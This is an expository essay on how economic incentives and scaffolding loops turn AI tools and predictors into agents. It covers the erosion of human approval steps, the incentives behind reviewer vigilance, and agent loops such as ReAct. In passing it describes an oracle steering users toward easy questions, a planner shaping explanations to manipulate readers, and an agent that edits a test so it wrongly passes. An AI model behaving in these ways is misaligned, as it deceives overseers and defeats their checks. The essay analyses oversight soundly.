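# Economic and scaffolding pressures that turn AI predictors and tools into agents

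## Tools, predictors and agents

A tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. A route planner, for example, draws a route on a map, and the user does the driving. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps, such as a trading program that buys and sells shares without human approval.

Tool AI is appealing because it can do good without having good aims. A route planner doesn't need to have safe arrival as a goal, because the driver decides whether to take the route. The protection comes from this approval step, in which a person must accept an output before it takes effect. But the people who build and use a system can remove that step, and sometimes they benefit from doing so. Much of the argument over tool AI is therefore about whether a system that is safe as a tool will remain one.

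### Karnofsky's distinction

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the distinction its best-known form while assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that worked on giving future superhuman AI goals compatible with human welfare. He thought the institute had simply assumed that such an AI would be an agent. He debated an alternative with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, in a published exchange of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketched this alternative as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes and predicts from a fixed body of data what each possible action would lead to. It then selects the action with the best score, and its last line reports that action.

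Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, boiled this down to two steps. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given data *D*:

*A\** = argmax over *A* of *P*(*A*, *D*)

A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A\** is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well, whereas an agent executes *A\**. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. He argued that a general AI of this kind could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

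He also argued that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system at least as able as people across intellectual tasks. His main evidence was ordinary software. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them. If so, a programmer can always leave out the instruction to act.

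Tallinn worried that the instruction to act is very short, so someone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it for the best next move and carries out each answer. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but doubted that anyone sensible would want to. He gave the example of Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn also asked whether competition would put pressure on groups with rival systems to cut the time each system spends waiting for its next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that it would, but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a system would probably take control before a race could develop.

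By the end of their exchange, Tallinn thought there was a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and not be used to create another kind of AGI. He summarised Karnofsky's estimate for the same combination as 99% or more, which Karnofsky accepted as close enough. Karnofsky attributed the gap more to philosophy and intuitions about how people would use such a system than to computer science. That looks right, since they disagreed about whether people would turn a tool into an agent, and neither seriously doubted that it was possible.

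### Oracles and predictors

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Tallinn passed on a classification from a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. A tool would count as an oracle under this classification, and in 2011 Karnofsky accepted that label. By 2012 he wanted to distinguish the two, because the institute's writers usually pictured an oracle as an agent in a box. Such an oracle has a utility function, which measures how good outcomes are for it, and its makers either confine it by force or design the function so that it prefers to answer helpfully.

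The difference matters because a standing goal can affect more than the answer to the current question. An oracle that aims for a good record of answers might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, a danger that Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes from Bostrom's book. Karnofsky's tool has no such goal. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick users deliberately.

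A predictor is simpler than either. It is a model trained to estimate what is true or what comes next, and it needs no parameter *P* and no list of actions. The most important example is the language model, a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the nonprofit LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that a language model, as a model of its training text, has no goals, but that developers can easily give it some. Developers can do this with the software they put around the model, with instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses), or with reinforcement learning.

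Reinforcement learning trains a system to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Formally, the system maximises the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe training of this kind as a search through possible policies, or rules of behaviour, for one that earns the most. People can hand out the rewards directly, or a computer program can do it, including a second neural network that has learned to predict how a person would rate the behaviour. When a language model trains only on text, the correction depends on how well it predicted the text. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward.

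### Agency in degrees

Researchers use the word "agency" in several senses. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) finds general agreement that agency involves acting independently and influencing the environment in pursuit of goals, but notes that the AI field applies the word much more loosely than people who study human behaviour do.

Fornasiere and colleagues split agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

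- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns from observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count one class double.
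- Intelligence, or capability, covers learning, memory and reasoning.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and weakening any one of these should lower the risk substantially. For example, an intelligent system with goals cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and if it has wide affordances but no goals, nothing directs its use of them toward any particular outcome.

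Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing each step. It is close to what *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls independent operation, which is how far a system proceeds on reasonable assumptions before asking. That paper distinguishes independent operation from goal persistence, which is how much a system keeps trying new approaches after the first one fails. Autonomy also differs from affordances, since a coding assistant may be able to delete files but still need permission for every deletion.

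A route planner and a self-driving car show how these properties can vary separately. Both search for a good route, possibly with the same algorithm, so the car need not be better at choosing roads. The planner's only affordance is a screen, whereas the car controls its own steering and brakes. The planner is finished once it has drawn the route, while the car keeps working towards the destination through red lights and diversions. A driver using a planner approves each turn by making it, but a passenger in the car may approve only the destination. Many products fall in between. Navigation software that reroutes on its own when traffic builds up is a little more autonomous than a printed map, though it still only displays routes. A car that holds its lane while the driver watches the road has many of the affordances of a self-driving car but much less autonomy.

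Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses a thermostat as an example. On one definition, the thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to reach it. An observer can draw that boundary, or describe that goal, in several ways. Karnofsky drew the boundary around Google Maps and its display. But Gwern observes that many drivers follow the directions and collectively change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Taken together, the software and those drivers look more like an agent than the software alone.

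Karnofsky's tool and a pure predictor differ in goal-directedness. By the standard that Fornasiere and colleagues apply to a chess engine, a planner that prefers quick routes to slow ones has a goal, even if only for one query. Karnofsky would answer that scoring routes is not wanting anything, since the program has no instruction to bring the best route about. Even so, his tool searches internally for the best action and relies on people to control what follows. By contrast, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the planned Scientist AI as a system for honest prediction with no goals of its own.

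### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He allowed that a tool might be the right design, but he disputed that a safe one would be simple to build and that developers would naturally arrive at it.

On the first point he started with Google Maps, which does not check every possible route. A planner has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on the search method as well as the goal. Computer scientists took about thirty years to work out how to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, even though anyone can predict what a given sequence of moves will do. A planner that did better than people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Karnofsky's few lines depended on four components that nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants,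 a model of the world, a planning method and a way to explain the result.

The explanation may be the hardest of these. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of move sequences. Developers could require plans that people understand, but the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

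Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for an ambitious goal will probably be a long series of technical steps, such as running an algorithm or emailing a politician, and a person approving it must rely on the tool's summary. Safety then depends on the rule that defines a good summary, just as an agent's safety depends on its goals. This objection is serious for planners far cleverer than their users, but much weaker for a driving route or a short piece of code that a programmer can read and test.

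Yudkowsky's second point was that people already build many systems that act without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and factory robots move without first proposing each action to a person. People notice the software that talks to them and overlook the rest, where, as he put it, "human advice is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". This weakens Karnofsky's prediction more than his proposal, because most software could perhaps run as a tool, as Karnofsky said, even if most of it does not.

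Karnofsky replied in the comments that developers solve the explanation problem all the time. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps's calculations, but the map on the screen showed him what he needed to know. Yudkowsky thought it would be considerably harder to recover the reasons behind recommendations from the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar film recommendation contest, which blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good interfaces for doing so, but said this was only an intuition.

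In the same discussion he described how he would use a powerful planner. The operators would print a plan, question the program about it, adjust the program until the plan looked safe and then carry it out by other means. They would repeat this until the plans proved reliable, "at which point more automation may be called for". He had already written in his essay that developers could skip particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked. So the best-known advocate of tools treated the approval step as provisional, and he was counting on people to remove it slowly and only where experience had shown that they could.

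### Three pressures

The first pressure is cost, because having a person approve each step takes time and money. Gwern argues that agents will therefore displace tools wherever firms or armies compete. The second is scaffolding, the software that feeds a model prompts, memory and tools and carries out what it outputs. A scaffold can supply Tallinn's "master" loop to a language model that began as a text predictor. The third is learning, since a system that chooses its own data and experiments may, Gwern argues, come to reason better than one that only answers questions.

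## The economic case for removing the human step

In the economic half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people accept advice as a substitute when they can't get the result itself. Someone who asks a route planner for directions wants to arrive, ideally without having to drive, and someone who asks which share to buy wants the profit. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse at the job. Developers have begun to build them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite two products that OpenAI released in 2025: Operator, which uses a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and Codex, which carries out multi-step software tasks.

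This argument is more convincing for routine tasks than for personal decisions. Few people enjoy reconciling invoices, but someone choosing a house or a cancer treatment may want to make the decision themselves, and then good advice is all they want from an AI. Much paid work is more like reconciling invoices, though, and for that work Gwern also argues that the person becomes the slowest part of the process.

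### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of this effect. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. If an AI can do 54 minutes of a 60-minute task and a person spends the other 6 checking and approving the result, then *p* is 0.9. The task can go at most ten times faster while that human step remains.

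| Speed of the AI's part | Time with approval | Overall speedup | Time without approval | Further speedup from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 60 min | 1× | 54 min | 1.1× |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 min | 5.3× | 5.4 min | 2.1× |
| 100 times faster | 6.5 min | 9.2× | 0.5 min | 12× |

The approval takes six minutes in every row. At first it is a tenth of the job and hardly worth removing, but once the AI works 100 times faster, it is 92% of the job. A faster AI therefore makes removing the approval step more attractive, even though the reviewer is no slower.

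The limit applies to a single task or a single reviewer. A firm with thousands of separate tasks can hire more reviewers, each of whom clears ten an hour, so the six minutes raise its costs but don't limit how much it can do. They do limit the work when each action is urgent or has to wait for the one before.

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is such a case. Gwern points out that if a person accounted for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program could never run more than twice as fast, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals. He therefore finds the collapse of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, unsurprising. In August 2012, a faulty software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff had worked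 out what was wrong.

Trading firms responded by setting limits in advance on what a program may buy or lose, rather than by having people approve orders again. Other software checks each order against those limits, and staff can halt the program. A rule that American regulators adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automatic checks of this kind. People still control the trading in some sense, but they now approve the limits instead of individual trades.

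Gwern's other case is advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed the moves, and people, some of them not even grandmasters, won games by choosing well among the proposals. By his account, games around 2007 were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution then shrank largely to preparing openings before the game. Such teams survive mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows programs. Its leading players now draw most of their games against one another, so a person can add little.

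Chess players could count wins and easily see that human intervention had stopped helping, since every game has a clear result and a lost game harms nobody outside it. An insurer or a hospital usually has no such score, so it may remove the person too early or spend years keeping one who no longer helps.

### When dropping approval pays

A firm's choice comes down to a comparison of two costs. Let *q* be the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the firm's loss from each error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay. Without approval, the firm expects to lose *qL* per output. With approval, it pays *c* and still loses *q*(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors that the reviewer misses. Subtracting one from the other, the firm saves money by dropping approval when

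*c* > *q* · *d* · *L*

Suppose reviewing an output costs $5, the AI makes an error in 2% of its outputs, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. The review is then worth its price only if an error costs more than $5 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $417. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, that threshold rises to about $1,667.

A firm that follows this rule will rarely remove every approval, because stakes vary within the same job. A shop with the first model might let it pay refunds of up to $417 without approval and send larger ones to a member of staff. With the second model, the shop would raise the limit to $1,667. Automatic checks also raise the limit. If a cheap program catches half of the first model's errors before a person sees them, only 1% of outputs reach the reviewer with an error, and the break-even loss doubles to $833.

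Reviewers also introduce errors, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes 0.3% of correct outputs, and each wrong change does as much harm as a missed error. If the AI errs 0.5% of the time, the reviewer prevents an error in 0.3% of outputs and causes one in almost the same share. Approval is then worthless however high the stakes, even if it is free. Advanced chess seems to have passed this point. Gwern suspects flying may be near it, since most airline accidents now involve human error and it's unclear whether a pilot overseeing an autopilot makes the flight safer on balance.

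A more serious problem with the rule is that *L* includes only the losses the firm bears. For example, each claim that an insurer's AI wrongly rejects might cost the insurer $400 in complaints and lost business and cost the customer another $1,600. At an error rate of 2%, a $5 review that catches 60% of errors prevents $24 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But only $4.80 of that harm would fall on the insurer, so the insurer drops the review. Liability law can change this by making the firm pay for more of the damage.

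Rare disasters cause a similar error. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $460 million adds $460 to the expected loss from every action, far more than most everyday mistakes add, but the loss won't appear in a firm's records until the disaster happens. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so if a disaster would bankrupt it several times over, others bear the rest of the loss and the firm leaves that part out of its calculation.

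### Paying people to keep checking

So far *d*, the share of errors caught, has been fixed. But it depends on how hard the reviewer looks, and a reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to look hard. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

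Using the numbers above, suppose the firm can't observe effort and pays a bonus for every correct output. A careful check costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches 60% of errors. With an error rate of 2%, checking carefully raises the chance of a correct output by only 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $417 to make it worth the effort. With an error rate of 0.5%, the bonus must be at least $1,667. These bonuses equal the break-even losses, but the firm would have to pay them on nearly every output, including those the AI got right by itself.

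In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version. If pay rises linearly with measured accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*q* as errors become rarer. Other rules that reward accuracy alone may slow this growth, but the minimum payment still grows without limit.

The proof assumes that the firm can't fine its reviewers and that they care only about money and effort. Real reviewers also have professional pride and can lose their jobs, so the costs won't rise as steeply as the formula suggests. Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors on purpose as a remedy. If the firm puts a known error into 5% of outputs and pays about $167 for each one caught, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of them earns an average of $5 per output. That covers the reviewer's effort, and the average payment stays the same however rarely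 the AI fails. The firm also has to pay for a supply of cases with known answers and for making the planted errors indistinguishable from ordinary work, but these expenses are finite.

The paradox does not always lead to more autonomous AI either. Wharton's summary lists three responses a rational manager might choose, of which only the first removes the human step: rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

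Skill is a further difficulty. Gwern compares reviewers to drivers who follow satellite navigation until they can no longer find their own way. *The Institutional Window* (2026) puts this into a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to stay good enough to take over:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* measures how quickly people learn from its failures, and *γ* measures how quickly their skill fades without practice. If *φ* is 50 times *γ*, people must work half of all cases when the AI fails 2% of the time, and 80% when it fails 0.5% of the time. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and the formula is a theoretical result, not a measurement. But it includes a cost that the break-even rule leaves out. A firm that keeps people in reserve for emergencies has to give them work the AI could do more cheaply, and they need more of that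 work as the AI improves.

### What competition adds

This incentive exists even without competition, since a monopolist would also drop a review that costs $5 and saves it $4.80. Competition matters when a firm would prefer to keep human approval but loses customers to faster or cheaper rivals. Tallinn raised this pressure with Karnofsky in 2011.

Suppose two firms use the AI with a 2% error rate, and each error costs the firm that makes it $1,000. A $5 review now prevents $12 of expected loss, so a firm with no rival would keep the approval step. But suppose a firm that drops approval while its rival keeps it can deliver sooner, and takes business worth $10 per output from that rival. The table shows how each firm's profit per output changes from when both keep approval.

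| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$10, B: +$3 |
| Firm A drops approval | A: +$3, B: −$10 | A: −$7, B: −$7 |

A earns more by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it, and each ends up $7 worse off than if both had kept it, because the $10 is only a transfer between them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than they could have been.

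This outcome depends on speed bringing in $10 of business per output. If it brought in less than $7, both firms would keep approval. Customers might even pay the slower firm more if some of the errors affect them and they can see which firm checks its outputs. For example, an airline that advertised unsupervised maintenance software would probably attract few passengers. The pressure to remove approval should be strongest where buyers notice speed and price immediately but discover errors late or never.

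In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) derive a similar trap for automation in general. In their model, each firm saves an amount *s* for every task it gives to AI, but the displaced worker then has less to spend on the industry's products, which costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. Each of *N* equal firms bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss it causes, so it automates whenever *s* exceeds *ℓ*/*N*, although the firms together gain only when *s* exceeds *ℓ*. For example, suppose two firms each save $4 per task and each automated task costs the industry $6 in sales. Each firm counts only $3 of that loss and automates, and when both do so, each loses $2 per task. A monopolist would bear all $6 and keep the worker. The gap between what firms do and what would benefit them jointly widens as the number of competitors grows.

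This requires the lost sales to be larger than the saving. In the paper's illustration they are half as large, and the trap is milder. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the firms should stop at some point, but they automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. Even in that illustration, workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is far too much for most single industries. The model shows how competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them, but it's weak evidence that customers' lost wages will be the cause. In the case of approval, losses that fall on outsiders, as in the insurance example, seem a more likely cause.

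*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a different model to compare an economy whose AI can act with one whose AI can only advise. People in the model face problems of varying difficulty and produce output only when they, or someone they ask, know enough to solve them. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people help when the routine fails. Autonomous AI can fill either role, while non-autonomous AI can only help a human worker. The model assumes that computing power is abundant relative to human time.

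Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI, because AI that can only advise needs people to advise, and some computers sit idle when there aren't enough people. The effect on income varies with workers' knowledge. The least knowledgeable workers do best with AI that can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which takes over routine work and leaves them to handle the exceptions.

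The model also shows that the owners of computing power have the most to gain from autonomy. When AI can only advise, some computing power sits idle, so its rental price falls to zero and its owners earn nothing. When AI can act, that price equals the wage of a person with the same knowledge as the AI. Companies that have spent heavily on data centres therefore have a direct interest in agents. However, the model is biased towards autonomy because it assumes that an AI that can't solve a problem produces nothing, whereas a real agent may delete a database or pay the wrong supplier. Ide and Talamàs show what society gives up by forbidding AI to act, but they don't subtract the damage that AI might do by acting.

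Competition may also favour human teams for longer than a comparison of individual skills would suggest. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give an example with coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers with the reverse scores. Because a product needs both skills, the model combines the two scores using a kind of average that stays close to the lower score. A team of only coders or only writers scores 1.8, while a mixed team scores 5. An AI with middling scores in both skills could beat the average person and still lose to the mixed team.

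Firms also need their members to work together, and Imas and colleagues cite evidence that groups of AI agents are still poor at this. Their model predicts gradual change while AI replaces people inside mixed firms. But if AI agents became good enough at coordination, firms made up mostly of AI could outcompete human ones quite suddenly. Imas and colleagues call these scenarios rather than forecasts. Still, the scenarios suggest that a slow decline in the use of human approval so far is poor evidence that it will stay slow.

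### What happened in software

Software development is a good place to test the argument because firms adopted AI there early and their systems record every step. Developers submit a finished change as a pull request, and colleagues normally review it as an approval step before anyone merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise reflects company-wide changes. The paper attributes an increase of about 46% to the AI tools in its most cautious main estimate, which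 compares developers with colleagues in the same month.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

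This is close to what Gwern's argument predicts, and it happened within a year. The number of pull requests tripled and people still reviewed 68% of them, so they reviewed roughly twice as many as before, though reviews grew more slowly than the code did.

The company also saw no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that the company stopped reviewing changes where an error would have done little harm, consistent with the break-even rule. But reversals are a crude measure. They miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, which are the losses a firm would notice last. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on its spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an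 upper bound rather than an industry average.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects that stayed active throughout. AI changes were typically reviewed at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI changes.

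Studies disagree on whether human review delays AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, and suggested that they may be narrower and easier to assess. They may also merge faster because many get no independent review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), which studied open-source changes made by people together with AI, 79% of the merged changes had received no review or comment from anyone but their contributor.

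### Whether the bottleneck moves

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and compared what the two did next.

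The gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work unattended made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code) and opened about 150% more pull requests. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions that users can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A standard formula gives an idea of how restrictive this is. If *X* is the AI's output, *H* is human effort and both carry equal weight, the final output is

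*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises *Y* by about 21%, and making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the result resembles Amdahl's law, with human effort as the part that doesn't speed up.

Removing code review would loosen only one of these constraints. Much of the productivity gain disappears before review begins, since developers using all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as much code but opened only 2.5 times as many pull requests. The later drop, from pull requests to releases, reflects testing and decisions about what to publish as well as review. If a release takes 40 hours of coding, 10 of review and 50 of other work, coding ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 64. Dropping review as well cuts it to 54, a further speedup of about 19%, and the remaining human work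 then takes up 93% of the time. The company in He and colleagues' study moved much of its review to software and doubled the number of pull requests per developer, but the study did not measure how much the additional code accomplished.

Users may be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, though only slightly in some marketplaces. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Removing human approval would help with neither problem, and if quality is the problem, it could make it worse. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the gains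 could be larger.

A firm can profit from removing human approval even if its output doesn't rise. The break-even rule depends only on the cost of the review and the losses it prevents, not on the speed of the whole process. If a review costs $5 and prevents $3 in losses, the firm gains $2 by removing it, even if the finished work then waits a month for someone to decide how to use it.

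## How a loop of prompts turns a language model into an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can't open a file or send an email, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. In a chat window, the user makes up for this. Someone with a broken program pastes an error message into the window, copies the suggested fix into the file, runs the program again and pastes in the next error message.

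An agent loop is a short program that does this copying and pasting for the user. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), most agents built on language models use such a loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool (another piece of software), reads the result and then starts again.

### The loop step by step

In outline, the program looks like this:

```
history = goal + list of permitted actions
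repeat up to 50 times:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    result = execute(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

The user supplies the goal. On each pass, the program sends the whole history to the model and requests the next action, and the model returns a line of text such as "open price.py". The `execute` step is ordinary, non-AI code that parses and runs the command. The program then adds the command and its result to the history, so the next request includes both. The limit of 50 passes stops a run that is making no progress.

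Suppose a shop's software charges $110 for a $100 item with a $10 discount, and a developer sets the goal of making the failing price test pass. A run might go as follows.

| Pass | Text from the model | What the scaffold does | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Runs the test program | Expected 90, got 110 |
| 2 | Open price.py | Reads the file | Line 12 adds the discount to the price |
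| 3 | Make line 12 subtract the discount | Changes the file | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | Runs the test program | All tests passed |
| 5 | Finish | Ends the loop | (none) |

A person could have typed any of these five requests into a chat window, but here nobody read the answers before they took effect. To require approval, a programmer can add a line before `execute` that displays the action and waits for someone to accept it, and can delete that line just as easily. The trivial "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011 would have looked much like this one.

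The scaffold determines which actions the model can take. The model could change the file only because `execute` included code for changing files. If the permitted actions had been only searching and reading, the same model could have found the fault but not corrected it. The scaffold also makes the agent persistent, because the model stops after each answer and the loop prompts it again.

The scaffold also provides memory by including the whole history in each request, so the model has to process the earlier text again on every pass. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the twentieth request is 20,000 tokens long, and the twenty requests total 210,000.

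The model has to choose useful actions, interpret the results, notice when something has gone wrong and recognise when the job is done. A model trained only to continue text can do some of this, because the most likely continuation of a record of competent debugging is another competent step. But the loop executes bad choices as well as good ones. On the third pass, a model could have edited the test to expect 110, and the fourth pass would still have ended with all tests passed.

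### ReAct and Toolformer

Researchers were building such loops before the public heard of them. The best-known early version comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who worked with PaLM, a large Google language model, and left the model itself unchanged. They described an agent in the usual way, as a rule that picks an action *a*ₜ given the context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

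where each *o* is an observation, such as the text of a web page. Their addition was to let the model write a thought in place of an action. If *A* is the set of actions and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent now chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, where it can help the model choose its next action ("I need to search for the first magazine, then the second").

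For questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model had three actions: search for an article, look up a word in it, and finish with an answer. The researchers wrote six worked examples by hand and put them in the prompt. The model answered 27.4% of these questions correctly with the loop and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without looking anything up. On a second test, which asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, it scored 60.9% with the loop and 56.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone. The best results came from starting with one method and switching to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

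Among wrong answers that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% when the model only reasoned and for none when it could search. But 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

The loop showed larger gains on tasks that require action. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding a pepper shaker, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, with only one or two examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for this success, attributing it to how closely the examples resembled the tasks. It found that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could worsen the results. If that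 is right, the people who wrote the examples did much of the planning.

Meta trained its Toolformer model to decide when to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine or a translation system, and how to use the results (*List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, 2023). This required access to the model's internals and some computing power, whereas ReAct required only a prompt and a few lines of code, so anyone who could send text to a good model could copy it.

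### Spring 2023

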